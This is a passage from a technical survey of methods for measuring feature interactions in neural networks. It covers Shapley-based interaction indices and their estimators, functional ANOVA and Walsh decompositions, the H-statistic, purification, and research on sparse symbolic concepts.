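I(S) = Σ [t!(n − s − t)!/(n − s + 1)!] · Δₛ(T), over all sets T outside S

Here s is the size of S, and Δₛ(T) is the contrast of S with the features in T kept and the rest masked. In terms of dividends, S receives a(T)/(t − s + 1) from every set T of size t that contains it. The pair of features 1 and 2 receives 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, which is also the average of its two contrasts, 2 and 5.

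Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom. For a pair, it requires the score to equal the Shapley value of one feature in the game where the other is always present, minus its Shapley value where the other is absent. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 4.5 when feature 2 is always present and 1 when feature 2 is absent, so the score is again 3.5. The index does not satisfy efficiency, since the scores of the single features already add up to the whole output of 6 and the three pairs add another 6.5.

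*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores efficiency. The user chooses a maximum order k. Each set of up to k features keeps its own dividend, and the dividend a(T) of any larger set T, with t features, is split equally among the sets of size k inside it, so each receives a(T)/C(t, k). With k = 2, the dividend of 3 for all three features adds 1 to each pair, so the score for features 1 and 2 is 2 + 1 = 3. The added interaction distribution axiom forbids passing any of a larger interaction down to sets smaller than k. The index's name comes from the paper's proof that the lower-order scores are the terms of a Taylor series and the top-order scores make up the remainder.

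Tsai and colleagues start instead from prediction. Their index, Faith-Shap, consists of the scores E(T), for sets up to a maximum order ℓ, that best reproduce the outputs on masked inputs. It minimises

Σ μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ E(T)]²

where the outer sum runs over sets S and the inner sum over the subsets T of S with at most ℓ members. The weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1)/[C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)], and the fit has to be exact with everything masked and with everything kept. With ℓ = 1, the solution is the Shapley value. In general it is

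E(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(ℓ − s) · [s/(ℓ + s)] · C(ℓ, s) · Σ [C(t − 1, ℓ)/C(t + ℓ − 1, ℓ + s)] · a(T)

with the sum over sets T that contain S and have more than ℓ members. For ℓ = 2 and a dividend of size three, each pair receives 1/2 of it and each single feature receives −1/6. The pair of features 1 and 2 therefore gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the single features get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | Sum |
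| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

All three satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. They differ on the rest:

| Index | Efficiency | Recursion | Interaction distribution | Best weighted fit |
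| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction | no | yes | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | yes |

### Why the answers differ

For pairs, the three indices average the same contrasts but weight the contexts differently. Suppose each of the other features is kept independently with probability p. In the example, the contrast of features 1 and 2 is 2 when feature 3 is masked and 5 when it is kept, so its expected value is 2 + 3p. The Shapley interaction index averages this evenly over all p from 0 to 1, so the mean p is 1/2 and the index is 3.5. Shapley-Taylor of order two uses the weight 2(1 − p), which puts more weight on contexts with most features masked. This lowers the mean p to 1/3 and the index to 3. Faith-Shap of order two uses 6p(1 − p), which puts more weight on contexts with about half the features kept. Its mean p is 1/2,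 so it also gives 3.5.

Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index agree only in small games. For example, a pair's share of a four-feature dividend is 1/3 under the Shapley interaction index, 0.3 under Faith-Shap and 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor.

Tsai and colleagues use a game of 11 workers to show how much the weighting can matter. One worker alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces 1 unit per worker, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, because pairs sometimes fail to cooperate. The contrast for two workers is 1.9 with nobody else present, −1.1 with one other, and −0.1 with two or more others. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1.

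Tsai and colleagues consider −0.1 the natural answer, and in most contexts it is. But the jump in output when a second worker arrives is also a real interaction, and Shapley-Taylor reflects it because that index gives small groups the most weight. The disagreement is about which contexts matter, and the axioms do not settle that. For a text classifier, the choice of index depends on whether one cares more about how two words interact in a nearly empty review or in a nearly complete one.

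Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority vote to argue in the other direction. With three features, the output is 1 if at least two are kept and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair, which they find unreasonable for a function made up entirely of interactions, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. The zero is the correct average of a pair's contrasts, which are +1 with the third feature masked and −1 with it kept, but it is a poor measure of strength because the pair interacts in both contexts. Faith-Shap of order two also gives 0 to every pair, and 1/3 to every single feature, so anyone who looked only at its scores would mistake the majority vote for an additive function.

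The Shapley interaction index does record the interaction at order three, with a score of −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that for majority votes with more features, the index summed over all sets grows in magnitude without limit and changes sign from one game size to the next, even though the vote's output never exceeds 1.

### What each index is good for

The Shapley interaction index is useful for comparing feature sets because a pair's score does not depend on the maximum order reported. However, its scores do not generally add up to the prediction. For a product of n features with output 1, the scores of all pairs add up to n/2.

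Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg later corrected the index so that its parts do add up. With a maximum order of two, the correction subtracts half of each pair's score from each of its two features. In the example, feature 1 becomes 3 − ½(3.5 + 1.5) = 0.5 and the other two become −0.5. Faith-Shap gives the same values here, but the two methods give different results once four features interact. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) applied the corrected index to a small neural network that predicts Californian house prices. For one house in San Francisco, the Shapley values of longitude and latitude were both positive. After the correction, most of latitude's contribution moved to the pair, which makes sense because latitude alone does not identify a city.

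Shapley-Taylor is the best choice for keeping higher-order interactions out of the low-order terms. In the example, feature 2 has no effect by itself, and only Shapley-Taylor gives it a score of 0. The drawback is that the top-order terms absorb everything left over. The score for the pair of features 1 and 2 falls from 3 to 2 when the maximum order rises from two to three, because the three-way interaction then has its own score.

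Faith-Shap is the best of the three for predicting masked outputs. In the example, its scores miss each of the six partly masked outputs by 0.5, for a total squared error of 1.5. The Shapley-Taylor scores get the three single-feature outputs right and miss the three pair outputs by 1, for a total of 3. But Faith-Shap's single-feature terms are regression coefficients, and reading them as main effects would be a mistake: keeping feature 2 never lowers the output, yet its term is −0.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues raise this objection against corrected Shapley interaction scores, using the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + cx₁x₂x₃. The corrected main effects there are 1 − c/6, which turn negative when c exceeds 6. (Their paper gives 1 − c/3, but then the parts would not add up to the output.)

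None of these pair scores shows that an interaction has order two. Take Faith-Shap's six terms from the example and treat them as a game of their own:

0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ + 3.5x₁x₂ + 1.5x₁x₃ + 1.5x₂x₃

This game has no three-way interaction, but it has the same Shapley values, Shapley interaction scores for pairs, and Faith-Shap scores of order two as the original. Only the order-three score differs, at 3 in the original game and 0 in this one. Strong pairwise Shapley interactions in a network are therefore compatible with interactions of any higher order.

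### Sampling

Computing exact scores requires the output for all 2ⁿ masked inputs, which is feasible up to about 25 features. With more features, researchers have to estimate the scores. The oldest method draws random orderings of the features and averages the contrasts computed along each one. Most of the computation is wasted, because an ordering helps to estimate the Shapley interaction index of a pair only when the two features are adjacent in it.

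Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, avoid this waste by rewriting each score as a weighted sum of outputs rather than of contrasts. For features 1 and 2 in the example, the Shapley interaction index is

½[v(∅) − v(1) − v(2) + v(12) + v(3) − v(13) − v(23) + v(123)] = ½(0 − 1 − 0 + 3 + 0 − 1 − 0 + 6) = 3.5

The score for features 1 and 3 uses the same eight outputs with different signs, so one run of the network can update the estimates for every set. SHAP-IQ draws subsets at random, multiplies each output by its known weight, and divides by the probability of drawing that subset. The estimates are unbiased, and the chance of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where K is the number of draws and σ² is the variance of a single draw.

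SHAP-IQ had lower errors than sampling by orderings for both the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices. Fumagalli and colleagues tested it with a DistilBERT classifier on 50 film reviews of 14 words, and with a ResNet18 image classifier on 50 photographs divided into 14 regions. The largest budget was 2¹⁴ (16,384) runs per input, which is as many as an exact calculation takes with 14 features. A synthetic game with 30 features was a harder test, since the same budget covers only about 0.0015% of the subsets. In that game, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than every competitor, including the regression method for Faith-Shap that had been more accurate on the film reviews.

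### Weighted regression

Faith-Shap is the solution of a regression, so one can estimate it by fitting that regression to a sample of masked inputs. Tsai and colleagues counted how many model runs each index needed to bring the average squared error of its pair scores below 0.001. On film reviews of 15 words with a BERT classifier, Faith-Shap needed 887 runs, Shapley-Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. On a bank marketing dataset with 17 features, the numbers were 894, 7,368 and 10,422. Exact calculation would have taken 32,768 runs for the reviews and 131,072 for the bank data. Tsai and colleagues estimated the other two indices from random orderings of the features, so the differences reflect the estimators as much as the indices.

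*SHAP-IQ* considered it unlikely that the Shapley interaction index could also be the solution of a regression. A year later, Fumagalli and colleagues proved that it is for pairs. The resulting estimator, KernelSHAP-IQ, first fits Shapley values to the sampled outputs, then fits the pair scores to the remaining errors. In the second fit, a pair's score is multiplied by −½ for subsets that contain exactly one of its two members. For the subset that contains only feature 1, the Shapley values predict 3 and the correction is −½(3.5 + 1.5) = −2.5, so the combined prediction is 0.5, while the true output is 1.

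For orders above two, the method relies on a conjecture that Fumagalli and colleagues checked numerically but did not prove. They tested the method on games with 8 to 40 features. KernelSHAP-IQ clearly beat the sampling methods on house prices and bike rentals. On the film reviews, it matched the best of them, SVARM-IQ (a refinement of SHAP-IQ), for pairs and beat it for triples. KernelSHAP-IQ builds each order's estimates on those of the order below, so early errors carry over. The number of unknowns also grows quickly. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to fit.

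### Tree surrogates with a correction

The most recent of these estimators, ProxySHAP, replaces the network with a model whose interactions are easy to compute. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) run the network on a sample of masked inputs, train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the outputs, and then calculate the trees' interaction scores exactly.

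This is possible because each leaf of a tree is a simple game. A leaf that an input reaches when feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent corresponds to x₁(1 − x₂) = x₁ − x₁x₂, so its dividends are 1 for feature 1 and −1 for the pair. Multiplying each leaf's dividends by its predicted value and summing over all leaves gives the scores of the whole ensemble, in time proportional to the size of the trees.

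The trees do not match the network perfectly, so their scores are biased. Because the scores are linear, the network's score for any set is the trees' score plus the score of the residual, the difference between the network and the trees. ProxySHAP can estimate the residual's score with the SHAP-IQ formula and add it as a correction. This removes the bias but adds sampling noise that grows with the order of the interaction.

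The noise comes mainly from two subsets that are rarely sampled. The Shapley interaction score of a set S puts a weight of about 1/n on the output with only S kept, and the same weight on the output with only S masked. If the sampler first picks a size at random and then a subset of that size, it is very unlikely to draw either one, because there are so many other subsets of the same size. When it does draw one, the estimator has to multiply the output by a large number to compensate. With 30 features, the multiplier is 465 for a pair and 4,495 for a triple. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance for a set of order s ≥ 2 grows no faster than nˢ⁻¹ divided by the number of samples, and that some games reach this rate. At that rate, going from pairs to triples with 30 features requires roughly 30 times as many samples for the same precision. The proof assumes independent samples that were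 not used to train the trees. ProxySHAP instead reuses its training samples for the correction, which worked better in practice.

The experiments agree with the theory. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction reduced the error for pairs in games with up to 90 features if the budget was large enough. For triples, it increased the error in games with more than 30 features, even at large budgets. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly below 30 features, or when the number of samples is far above nᵏ⁻¹ for a maximum order of k. In a separate test on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower and did not improve the explanations. The inputs in that test had about 60 to 72 features, and the budgets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 runs.

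Across 54 datasets, with 30 inputs explained in each, ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error relative to the size of the true scores, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ had lower error for pairs on some datasets with 30 to 36 features when the budget was large. ProxySHAP also worked on three datasets with 1,024 to 1,776 features, far more than the regression methods can handle.

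These results are less conclusive for neural networks than for models in general. In 24 of the 54 datasets, including every one with more than 35 features, the explained model was itself an ensemble of decision trees, which a tree surrogate should imitate easily. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and note that ProxySHAP kept its lead on the neural networks they tested. But exact scores for comparison were available only for small inputs, so on CLIP they had to judge the explanations by how well these predicted the network's behaviour.

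The surrogate's depth also limits the order of the interactions it can contain. By default, the trees in these experiments have at most six splits on any path to a leaf, so they contain no interaction above order six. The version tuned for very large inputs allows only three splits. Without the correction, ProxySHAP would report no interactions above those orders, even in networks that have them.

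## Measuring interactions as shares of variance

Shapley interaction scores divide up one prediction at a time. Someone deciding whether people can understand a network piece by piece may care more about how much of the variation in its output, across many inputs, an additive model could reproduce. The rest of the variation comes from interactions. If that share is 2%, a person who ignores interactions will usually predict the output almost correctly.

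Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define an interaction as the variance in the outcome that no smaller set of features can explain. They argue that without such a definition, main effects and interactions are ambiguous. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ appears to have two main effects and an interaction, but it can also be written as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which appears to have no main effects. Harsanyi dividends resolve this ambiguity by fixing a baseline. The first form is right for a baseline of 0 and the second for −1. The variance approach instead fixes a distribution of inputs.

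### The functional ANOVA decomposition

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948, and Ilya Sobol turned it into a standard tool for analysing computer simulations in 1990. It splits a function into one term for each set of features. If the features are independent, the terms follow from a recursion:

f_∅ = E[f(X)]

f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − Σ f_T(x_T), over all proper subsets T of S

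In words, hold the features in S at their values, average the output over all the others, and subtract whatever the smaller sets already explain. Writing out the recursion gives an alternating sum:

f_S(x_S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) E[f(X) | X_T = x_T], over all subsets T of S

This is the formula for the Harsanyi dividend, where v(T) is the average output when the features in T keep their values and the rest vary at random.

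Every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its features, whatever the values of its other features. It follows that any two different terms are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero. If S and T differ, one of them contains a feature i that the other lacks. Average the product over feature i first: the term without i stays constant and the term with i averages to zero. The terms therefore have no covariance, and their variances add up:

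Var(f) = Σ Var(f_S), over all nonempty sets S

The Sobol index of a set is its share of this total, Var(f_S)/Var(f). (Correlated features break the orthogonality, so the shares no longer add up in this simple way.)

If f = x₁x₂ and both features are uniform between 0 and 1, the mean of f is 1/4. The main effect of x₁ is x₁/2 − 1/4, because x₂ averages 1/2, and the main effect of x₂ has the same form. The interaction is (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2). Each main effect has variance 3/144 and the interaction has variance 1/144, so the main effects account for 6/7 of the variance, even though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call this function a pure interaction.

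The two descriptions are compatible because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn measure from a baseline of zero. Over the whole range, x₂ is almost always positive, so raising x₁ almost always raises the output. If the features range from −1 to 1, raising x₁ lowers the output as often as it raises it, so the main effects vanish and the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

### The H-statistic

The most widely known estimate of this kind comes from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. They start from partial dependence, the average output when some features take chosen values and the others keep the values found in the data. To compute it for features j and k, one overwrites those two features in every row of the dataset, runs the model on each altered row and averages the outputs. Call the result Fⱼₖ, shifted to have mean zero. If the two features do not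 interact, Fⱼₖ equals Fⱼ + Fₖ. The H-statistic measures the departure from this:

H²ⱼₖ = Σ [Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ]² / Σ Fⱼₖ²

Both sums run over the data points. For the product x₁x₂, with both inputs ranging from 0 to 1, H² is 1/7, which is also the interaction's share of the variance.

A second version tests whether feature j interacts with any other feature by comparing the whole model with Fⱼ plus the partial dependence on all the other features. A third version tests triples by removing the effects of single features and pairs. Friedman and Popescu first find the features that interact with something, then find their partners, and test triples only where a feature has several partners. This order saves a lot of computation, because directly calculating one pair's partial dependence at all N data points takes N² runs of the model.

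H² is a share of the variance of Fⱼₖ, not of the whole output. In the model 10x₃ + 0.1x₁x₂, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, features 1 and 2 have no main effects, so their H² is 1, the maximum, but their interaction accounts for only 0.01% of the output's variance. Friedman and Popescu warn about such cases and suggest dividing by the variance of the model's whole output instead, which gives the Sobol index when the features are independent.

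Small denominators also magnify noise. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a test on an ensemble of decision trees trained on synthetic data in which x₁ and x₂ interact. The H-statistic failed to identify that interaction and was highest for the pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀), although none of those four features affected the true outcome. This probably happened because the model barely used them, so H² was a ratio of two tiny numbers.

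Friedman and Popescu use two safeguards against this. They test only features that matter to the predictions, and they compare each H with its value when there are no interactions. To estimate that value, they generate artificial outcomes from a model with main effects only, refit the full model to them and recompute H. In a test with 5,000 data points and 100 features, of which eight mattered, this procedure correctly found one three-way interaction and one separate two-way interaction. They refitted their rule-based model ten times, which would take a lot of computation for a large neural network.

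### Purification

Surrogate models with explicit interaction terms reintroduce the ambiguity that Lengerich and colleagues describe. A fitting procedure can put part of a main effect into an interaction term without changing any prediction, and purification moves that part back into the main effect.

Here is a table for the AND of two on/off features, with everything stored in the interaction term:

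| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose all four cells are equally likely. The rows average 0 and 1/2. Subtract these averages from the table and add them to the main effect of x₁. The columns now average −1/4 and 1/4, and these amounts go to the main effect of x₂. Finally, move the average of each main effect into the constant. The constant is then 1/4, each main effect is −1/4 when its feature is off and 1/4 when it is on, and the interaction table is:

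| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ = 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

Doing the same for OR gives this table with the signs reversed. The interactions in AND and OR are therefore equally strong, and both have the pattern of XOR. Apart from the sign of the interaction, the two functions differ only in the constant. The four-point contrast is consistent with this, since it is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. The contrast doesn't need purification, because adding a main effect to the table doesn't change it.

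For larger models, the algorithm starts with the highest-order tables and works down to the lower-order ones. If some cells are more likely than others, setting the column averages to zero can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats the two steps until all the averages are zero. In tests on random tables, the first iteration moved almost everything. The method needs a function that is constant within each cell, such as an ensemble of decision trees, so to purify a neural network, one would first have to approximate it with such a function.

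Purification can greatly change what people conclude from a model. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict Californian house prices. The raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this error. They also re-examined an earlier study that had concluded that random forests are poor at learning interactions. Its simulated data included an "interaction only" setting and a "synergistic" setting, which seemed to contain different kinds of interaction. After purification, the interaction was the same size in both, but the main effects were three times as large in the synergistic setting. The forests had found interactions more easily when the features involved also had strong main effects. Any benchmark for interaction detection can mislead in the same way if its designers describe the data with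 unpurified formulas.

Purified effects still depend, sometimes strongly, on the distribution of inputs. If each feature of a two-way AND is on with probability p, independently of the other, the interaction's share of the variance is (1 − p)/(1 + p). It is 82% when p is 0.1, 33% when p is 0.5 and 5% when p is 0.9, although the function is the same. The share falls as p rises because each feature affects the output only when the other is on, which is rare when p is small and usual when p is large.

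### The Walsh expansion

Masking turns any input into a list of on/off features. If each feature is kept with probability 1/2, independently of the others, all 2ⁿ masked versions of an n-feature input are equally likely, and the functional ANOVA is especially simple. The variance here is across masked versions of one input, not across a dataset.

The building blocks are parity functions. With xᵢ = 1 for a kept feature and 0 for a masked one, the parity function of a set S is

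χ_S(x) = (−1)^(number of features in S that are kept)

so it is 1 when that number is even and −1 when it is odd. As O'Donnell (2021) shows in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, every function of on/off inputs is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), with f̂(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ f(x) χ_S(x)

The first sum runs over all sets of features and the second over all 2ⁿ masked inputs. The weights f̂(S) are the Walsh coefficients, often called Fourier coefficients.

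Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* that each term f̂(S)χ_S is the ANOVA term for S. This is because an ANOVA term averages to zero over each of its features, so if a feature has only two equally likely values, the term must take opposite values at them. Switching any feature in S therefore flips the term's sign, and the only functions of the features in S that behave this way are multiples of the parity χ_S.

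Since a parity is always 1 or −1, its square is 1, and the orthogonality of the terms gives Parseval's identity:

E[f(x)²] = Σ f̂(S)²

The variance is the sum of f̂(S)² over all nonempty sets S. The empty set is left out because its coefficient is the mean. The share of variance at order k (called degree k for polynomials) is the sum of f̂(S)² over sets of size k, divided by the variance.

These shares limit how accurate a simple surrogate can be. Dropping every Walsh term above order k gives the order-k approximation with the lowest average squared error over equally likely masks. That error equals the variance of the dropped terms.

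In the game from the previous section, v = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + 3x₁x₂x₃, main effects (order one) explain 70.2% of the variance, pairs (order two) add 26.3%, and the three-way interaction (order three) adds the remaining 3.5%. The three-way interaction has the largest dividend, supplying 3 of the 6 units of output on the full input. Its share of variance is small because x₁x₂x₃ is nonzero for only one of the eight masks, and lower-order terms can reproduce most of its variation.

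### Converting between the two bases

Dividends and Walsh coefficients describe the same function in two bases, products and parities. A single feature's parity is 1 − 2xᵢ, which is 1 at xᵢ = 0 and −1 at xᵢ = 1. The parity of a set T is the product of these factors over its members. Multiplying out produces a product of features for every subset S of T, with weight (−2)^|S|. Collecting these weights gives the dividends:

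a(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ f̂(T), over all sets T that contain S

Going the other way, xᵢ is half of 1 minus its parity, so

f̂(S) = (−1)^|S| Σ a(T)/2^|T|, over all sets T that contain S

For features 1 and 2 in the example, the Walsh coefficient is 2/4 + 3/8 = 7/8. This is a quarter of 3.5, the average of the pair's two contrasts. Any pair's Walsh coefficient is a quarter of its average contrast over all contexts, weighted equally.

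Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2024), in *SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, use a conversion of this kind to explain many inputs with little computation for each. One of their test cases was TIGER, a convolutional network that predicts how well guide RNA binds to its target. Its inputs are sequences of 26 letters from a four-letter alphabet, so they use a version of the Fourier expansion with four values per feature. They estimate the network's largest Fourier coefficients once, from samples across all possible sequences. For each new sequence, they convert the coefficients into dividends around that sequence, and then into Faith-Shap scores. Spread over 1,038 sequences, the whole calculation took 6.5 seconds per sequence, compared with two hours for SHAP-IQ. The interactions that both methods found had a correlation of 0.79, but Tsui and colleagues ran SHAP-IQ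 on only eight sequences. The approach also relies on a few coefficients being enough to describe the network, and the computation needed for the conversion grows exponentially with the order of the interactions.

### AND and parity

A function can be simple in one basis and complicated in the other. The table compares the parity of three features with their AND, which the earlier cat classifier computes.

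| Size of set | Number of sets | AND: dividend | AND: Walsh coefficient | Parity: dividend | Parity: Walsh coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −1/8 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1/8 | −8 | 1 |

Three-input AND has one nonzero dividend but eight Walsh coefficients, all of size 1/8. The seven coefficients for nonempty sets contribute equally to the variance, so orders one, two and three have shares of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. Main effects and pairwise interactions therefore explain 6/7 of the variance, although the only nonzero dividend is of order three.

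Parity has one nonzero Walsh coefficient, and all its variance is at order three. But its dividends are (−2)^|S| for every subset S, including the empty set. Each feature therefore has a main effect of −2, even though keeping or masking it is as likely to raise the output as to lower it.

The gap grows quickly with the number of features. The AND of 20 features still has only one nonzero dividend, but it has 1,048,576 Walsh coefficients of equal size, and 88% of its variance lies at orders 7 to 13. The parity of 20 features has one nonzero Walsh coefficient and 1,048,576 nonzero dividends, the largest of which is 1,048,576, even though the output stays between −1 and 1.

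"Sparse" and "low order" are therefore well defined only relative to a basis. A claim that a network uses few interactions, or that most of its interactions are small, could be true of its dividends but false of its Walsh coefficients, or vice versa.

If all coefficients above some order are exactly zero in one basis, they are also zero in the other, because both conversion formulas sum only over sets that contain S. Sparsity is then also preserved, up to a factor that depends on that order. For example, a function with 100 nonzero dividends, none above order four, has at most 1,600 nonzero Walsh coefficients, because each product of up to four features expands into at most 16 parities. The choice of basis therefore matters most for networks with high-order interactions, and for claims that those interactions are weak rather than absent.

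### ANOVA surrogates for trained networks

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies the variance approach to trained neural networks. It divides the range of each feature into a few bins, often five, and fits a surrogate to the network's predictions by least squares. The surrogate has a constant, one value per bin for each main effect, and a table for each pair of features with one value per cell. A recentring step, similar to purification with equal weights, makes the rows and columns of each table sum to zero. The strength of a pair's interaction is the root mean square of its table, and the table shows where in the feature space the interaction is strong.

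Five tests compared ORACLE with five Shapley-based methods, including Faith-Shap and SHAP-IQ. The first three used small networks trained on a synthetic function of five on/off features, aerofoil noise measurements with five features, and kin8nm, a standard regression dataset with about eight features. The last two used small networks trained on internal features of larger models: ResNet-18, an image classifier, and BERT, a language model. The ranking score measures how well a method identifies the five strongest pairs, where 1 is perfect. The scale score measures whether the reported strengths match the true ones in size as well as order.

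| Test | Ranking: ORACLE | Ranking: best Shapley method | Scale: ORACLE | Scale: best Shapley method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Aerofoil noise | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| kin8nm | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-18 features | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| BERT features | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

ORACLE's lead on the first three tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Kim and colleagues define the true strength of a pair as the size of its ANOVA term in the trained network, so they grade every method on a quantity that ORACLE estimates but the Shapley methods do not. The 95% intervals for the ranking scores also overlap heavily. On aerofoil noise, ORACLE's interval is 0.69 to 1.00 and its closest competitor's is 0.59 to 1.00.

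The method's good rankings may not come from the surrogate. In a separate comparison on the aerofoil data, averaging the network's output over each pair's grid independently scored 0.99 for ranking, while the full method, which fits all the terms together, scored 0.91. Increasing the number of bins per feature from five to nine lowered the ranking score from 0.98 to 0.85, because each pair then has 81 cells instead of 25 and many contain too little data.

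The losses on ResNet-18 and BERT features are more informative, since ORACLE lost there even on its own metric. Kim and colleagues compressed each model's internal features to eight numbers, each a mixture of many of the original features. They suggest that these mixtures interact at higher orders and that the network's output varies too much within a bin for one value per cell to describe it. The surrogate has no terms above order two, so a network's higher-order interactions can appear only as unexplained variance.

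## The claim that networks encode only a few interactions

ORACLE's surrogate includes no interactions beyond pairs. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University instead allows interactions of every order, and claims that a trained network uses only a few of them on any given input. If that is right, a short list of word groups or image regions, each with a number, predicts the network's output no matter which parts of the input are masked, and a person could read the list. Zhang's group calls the entries symbolic concepts.

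Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) illustrate the idea with the sentence "sit down and take it easy" in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. If a network has learned the idiom "take it easy", the presence of all three words pushes its output towards the meaning "calm down", and masking any of them removes this effect. They call this an AND relationship and measure its effect with the Harsanyi dividend.

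### The case for symbolic concepts

Qihan Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set three tests for treating such patterns as a network's real units of inference. (Jie Ren led the 2021 paper.) First, only a few of the 2ⁿ possible patterns must have a salient effect on the output for a given input (sparsity). Second, the patterns' effects must reproduce the output on every masked version of that input (universal matching). Third, different inputs of the same category must share salient patterns (transfer).

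Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, ran these tests on fully connected networks, image classifiers and networks for 3D point clouds. They divided each image or point cloud into 8 to 10 parts and called a pattern salient if its effect exceeded 5% of the strongest effect on that input. They found about 20 to 80 salient patterns per input, and the rest had effects close to zero.

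To test transfer, they raised the cut-off to 10% and collected the patterns that were most often salient within a category. A dictionary of 30 to 100 patterns usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient patterns on an average input. A salient pattern also tended to push different inputs in the same direction, with an average agreement above 80%. (The lowest possible score is 50%, because the measure takes the larger of the positive and negative shares.)

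Li and Zhang themselves raise the objection that the dividends might be only a mathematical transformation of the output. Their best answer is an experiment in which they trained networks on randomly changed labels or noisy inputs. The patterns then transferred less well and agreed less often in direction, whereas an artefact of the formula should not depend on the training labels.

Jie Ren and colleagues also checked the method against known answers. They trained two five-layer networks to reproduce functions built from AND and OR patterns, then compared the strongest dividends with the patterns in the functions. The overlap was 0.97 for one network and 0.98 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.87 and 0.90 on the same test. The result shows that dividends can recover such patterns from a network that has learned them, although the functions were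 of a kind that suits dividends.

The evidence for transfer between networks is more mixed. Li and Zhang found that between 50% and 95% of one network's salient patterns were also salient in another network trained for the same task, with higher figures for stronger patterns. Random sets of the same size overlapped by less than 5%, but this baseline was easy to beat because the random sets included patterns of every order. With ten features, only 55 patterns contain one or two features. If both networks' salient patterns all came from those 55, two random selections of 30 would overlap by about 55%.

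Jie Ren and colleagues used a stricter measure on pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each pattern, they took the smaller and the larger of its strengths in the two networks, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. On three tabular datasets, pairs of ordinary five-layer networks scored between 0.25 and 0.40. If two networks have equal total strength, these scores mean that they share 40% to 57% of it. Training on inputs altered to cause errors raised the scores to between 0.45 and 0.63.

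### Extracting AND and OR patterns

Dividends describe redundancy badly. If a classifier recognises sky when any of ten patches is blue, that one OR pattern produces 1,023 nonzero dividends, which are +1 for sets with an odd number of patches and −1 for sets with an even number. Much of the group's work therefore adds OR patterns, which take effect when at least one member is present.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, set out the procedure for language models. They select ten content words in a prompt, leave the other words in place, and run the model on all 1,024 ways of masking the ten. They then split each output v(T) into two parts:

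v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T)

v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T)

where γ(T) is a free number for each masked input. The AND effects are the dividends of the first part. The OR effects come from the same formula applied to the second part, with kept and masked features exchanged and the sign reversed:

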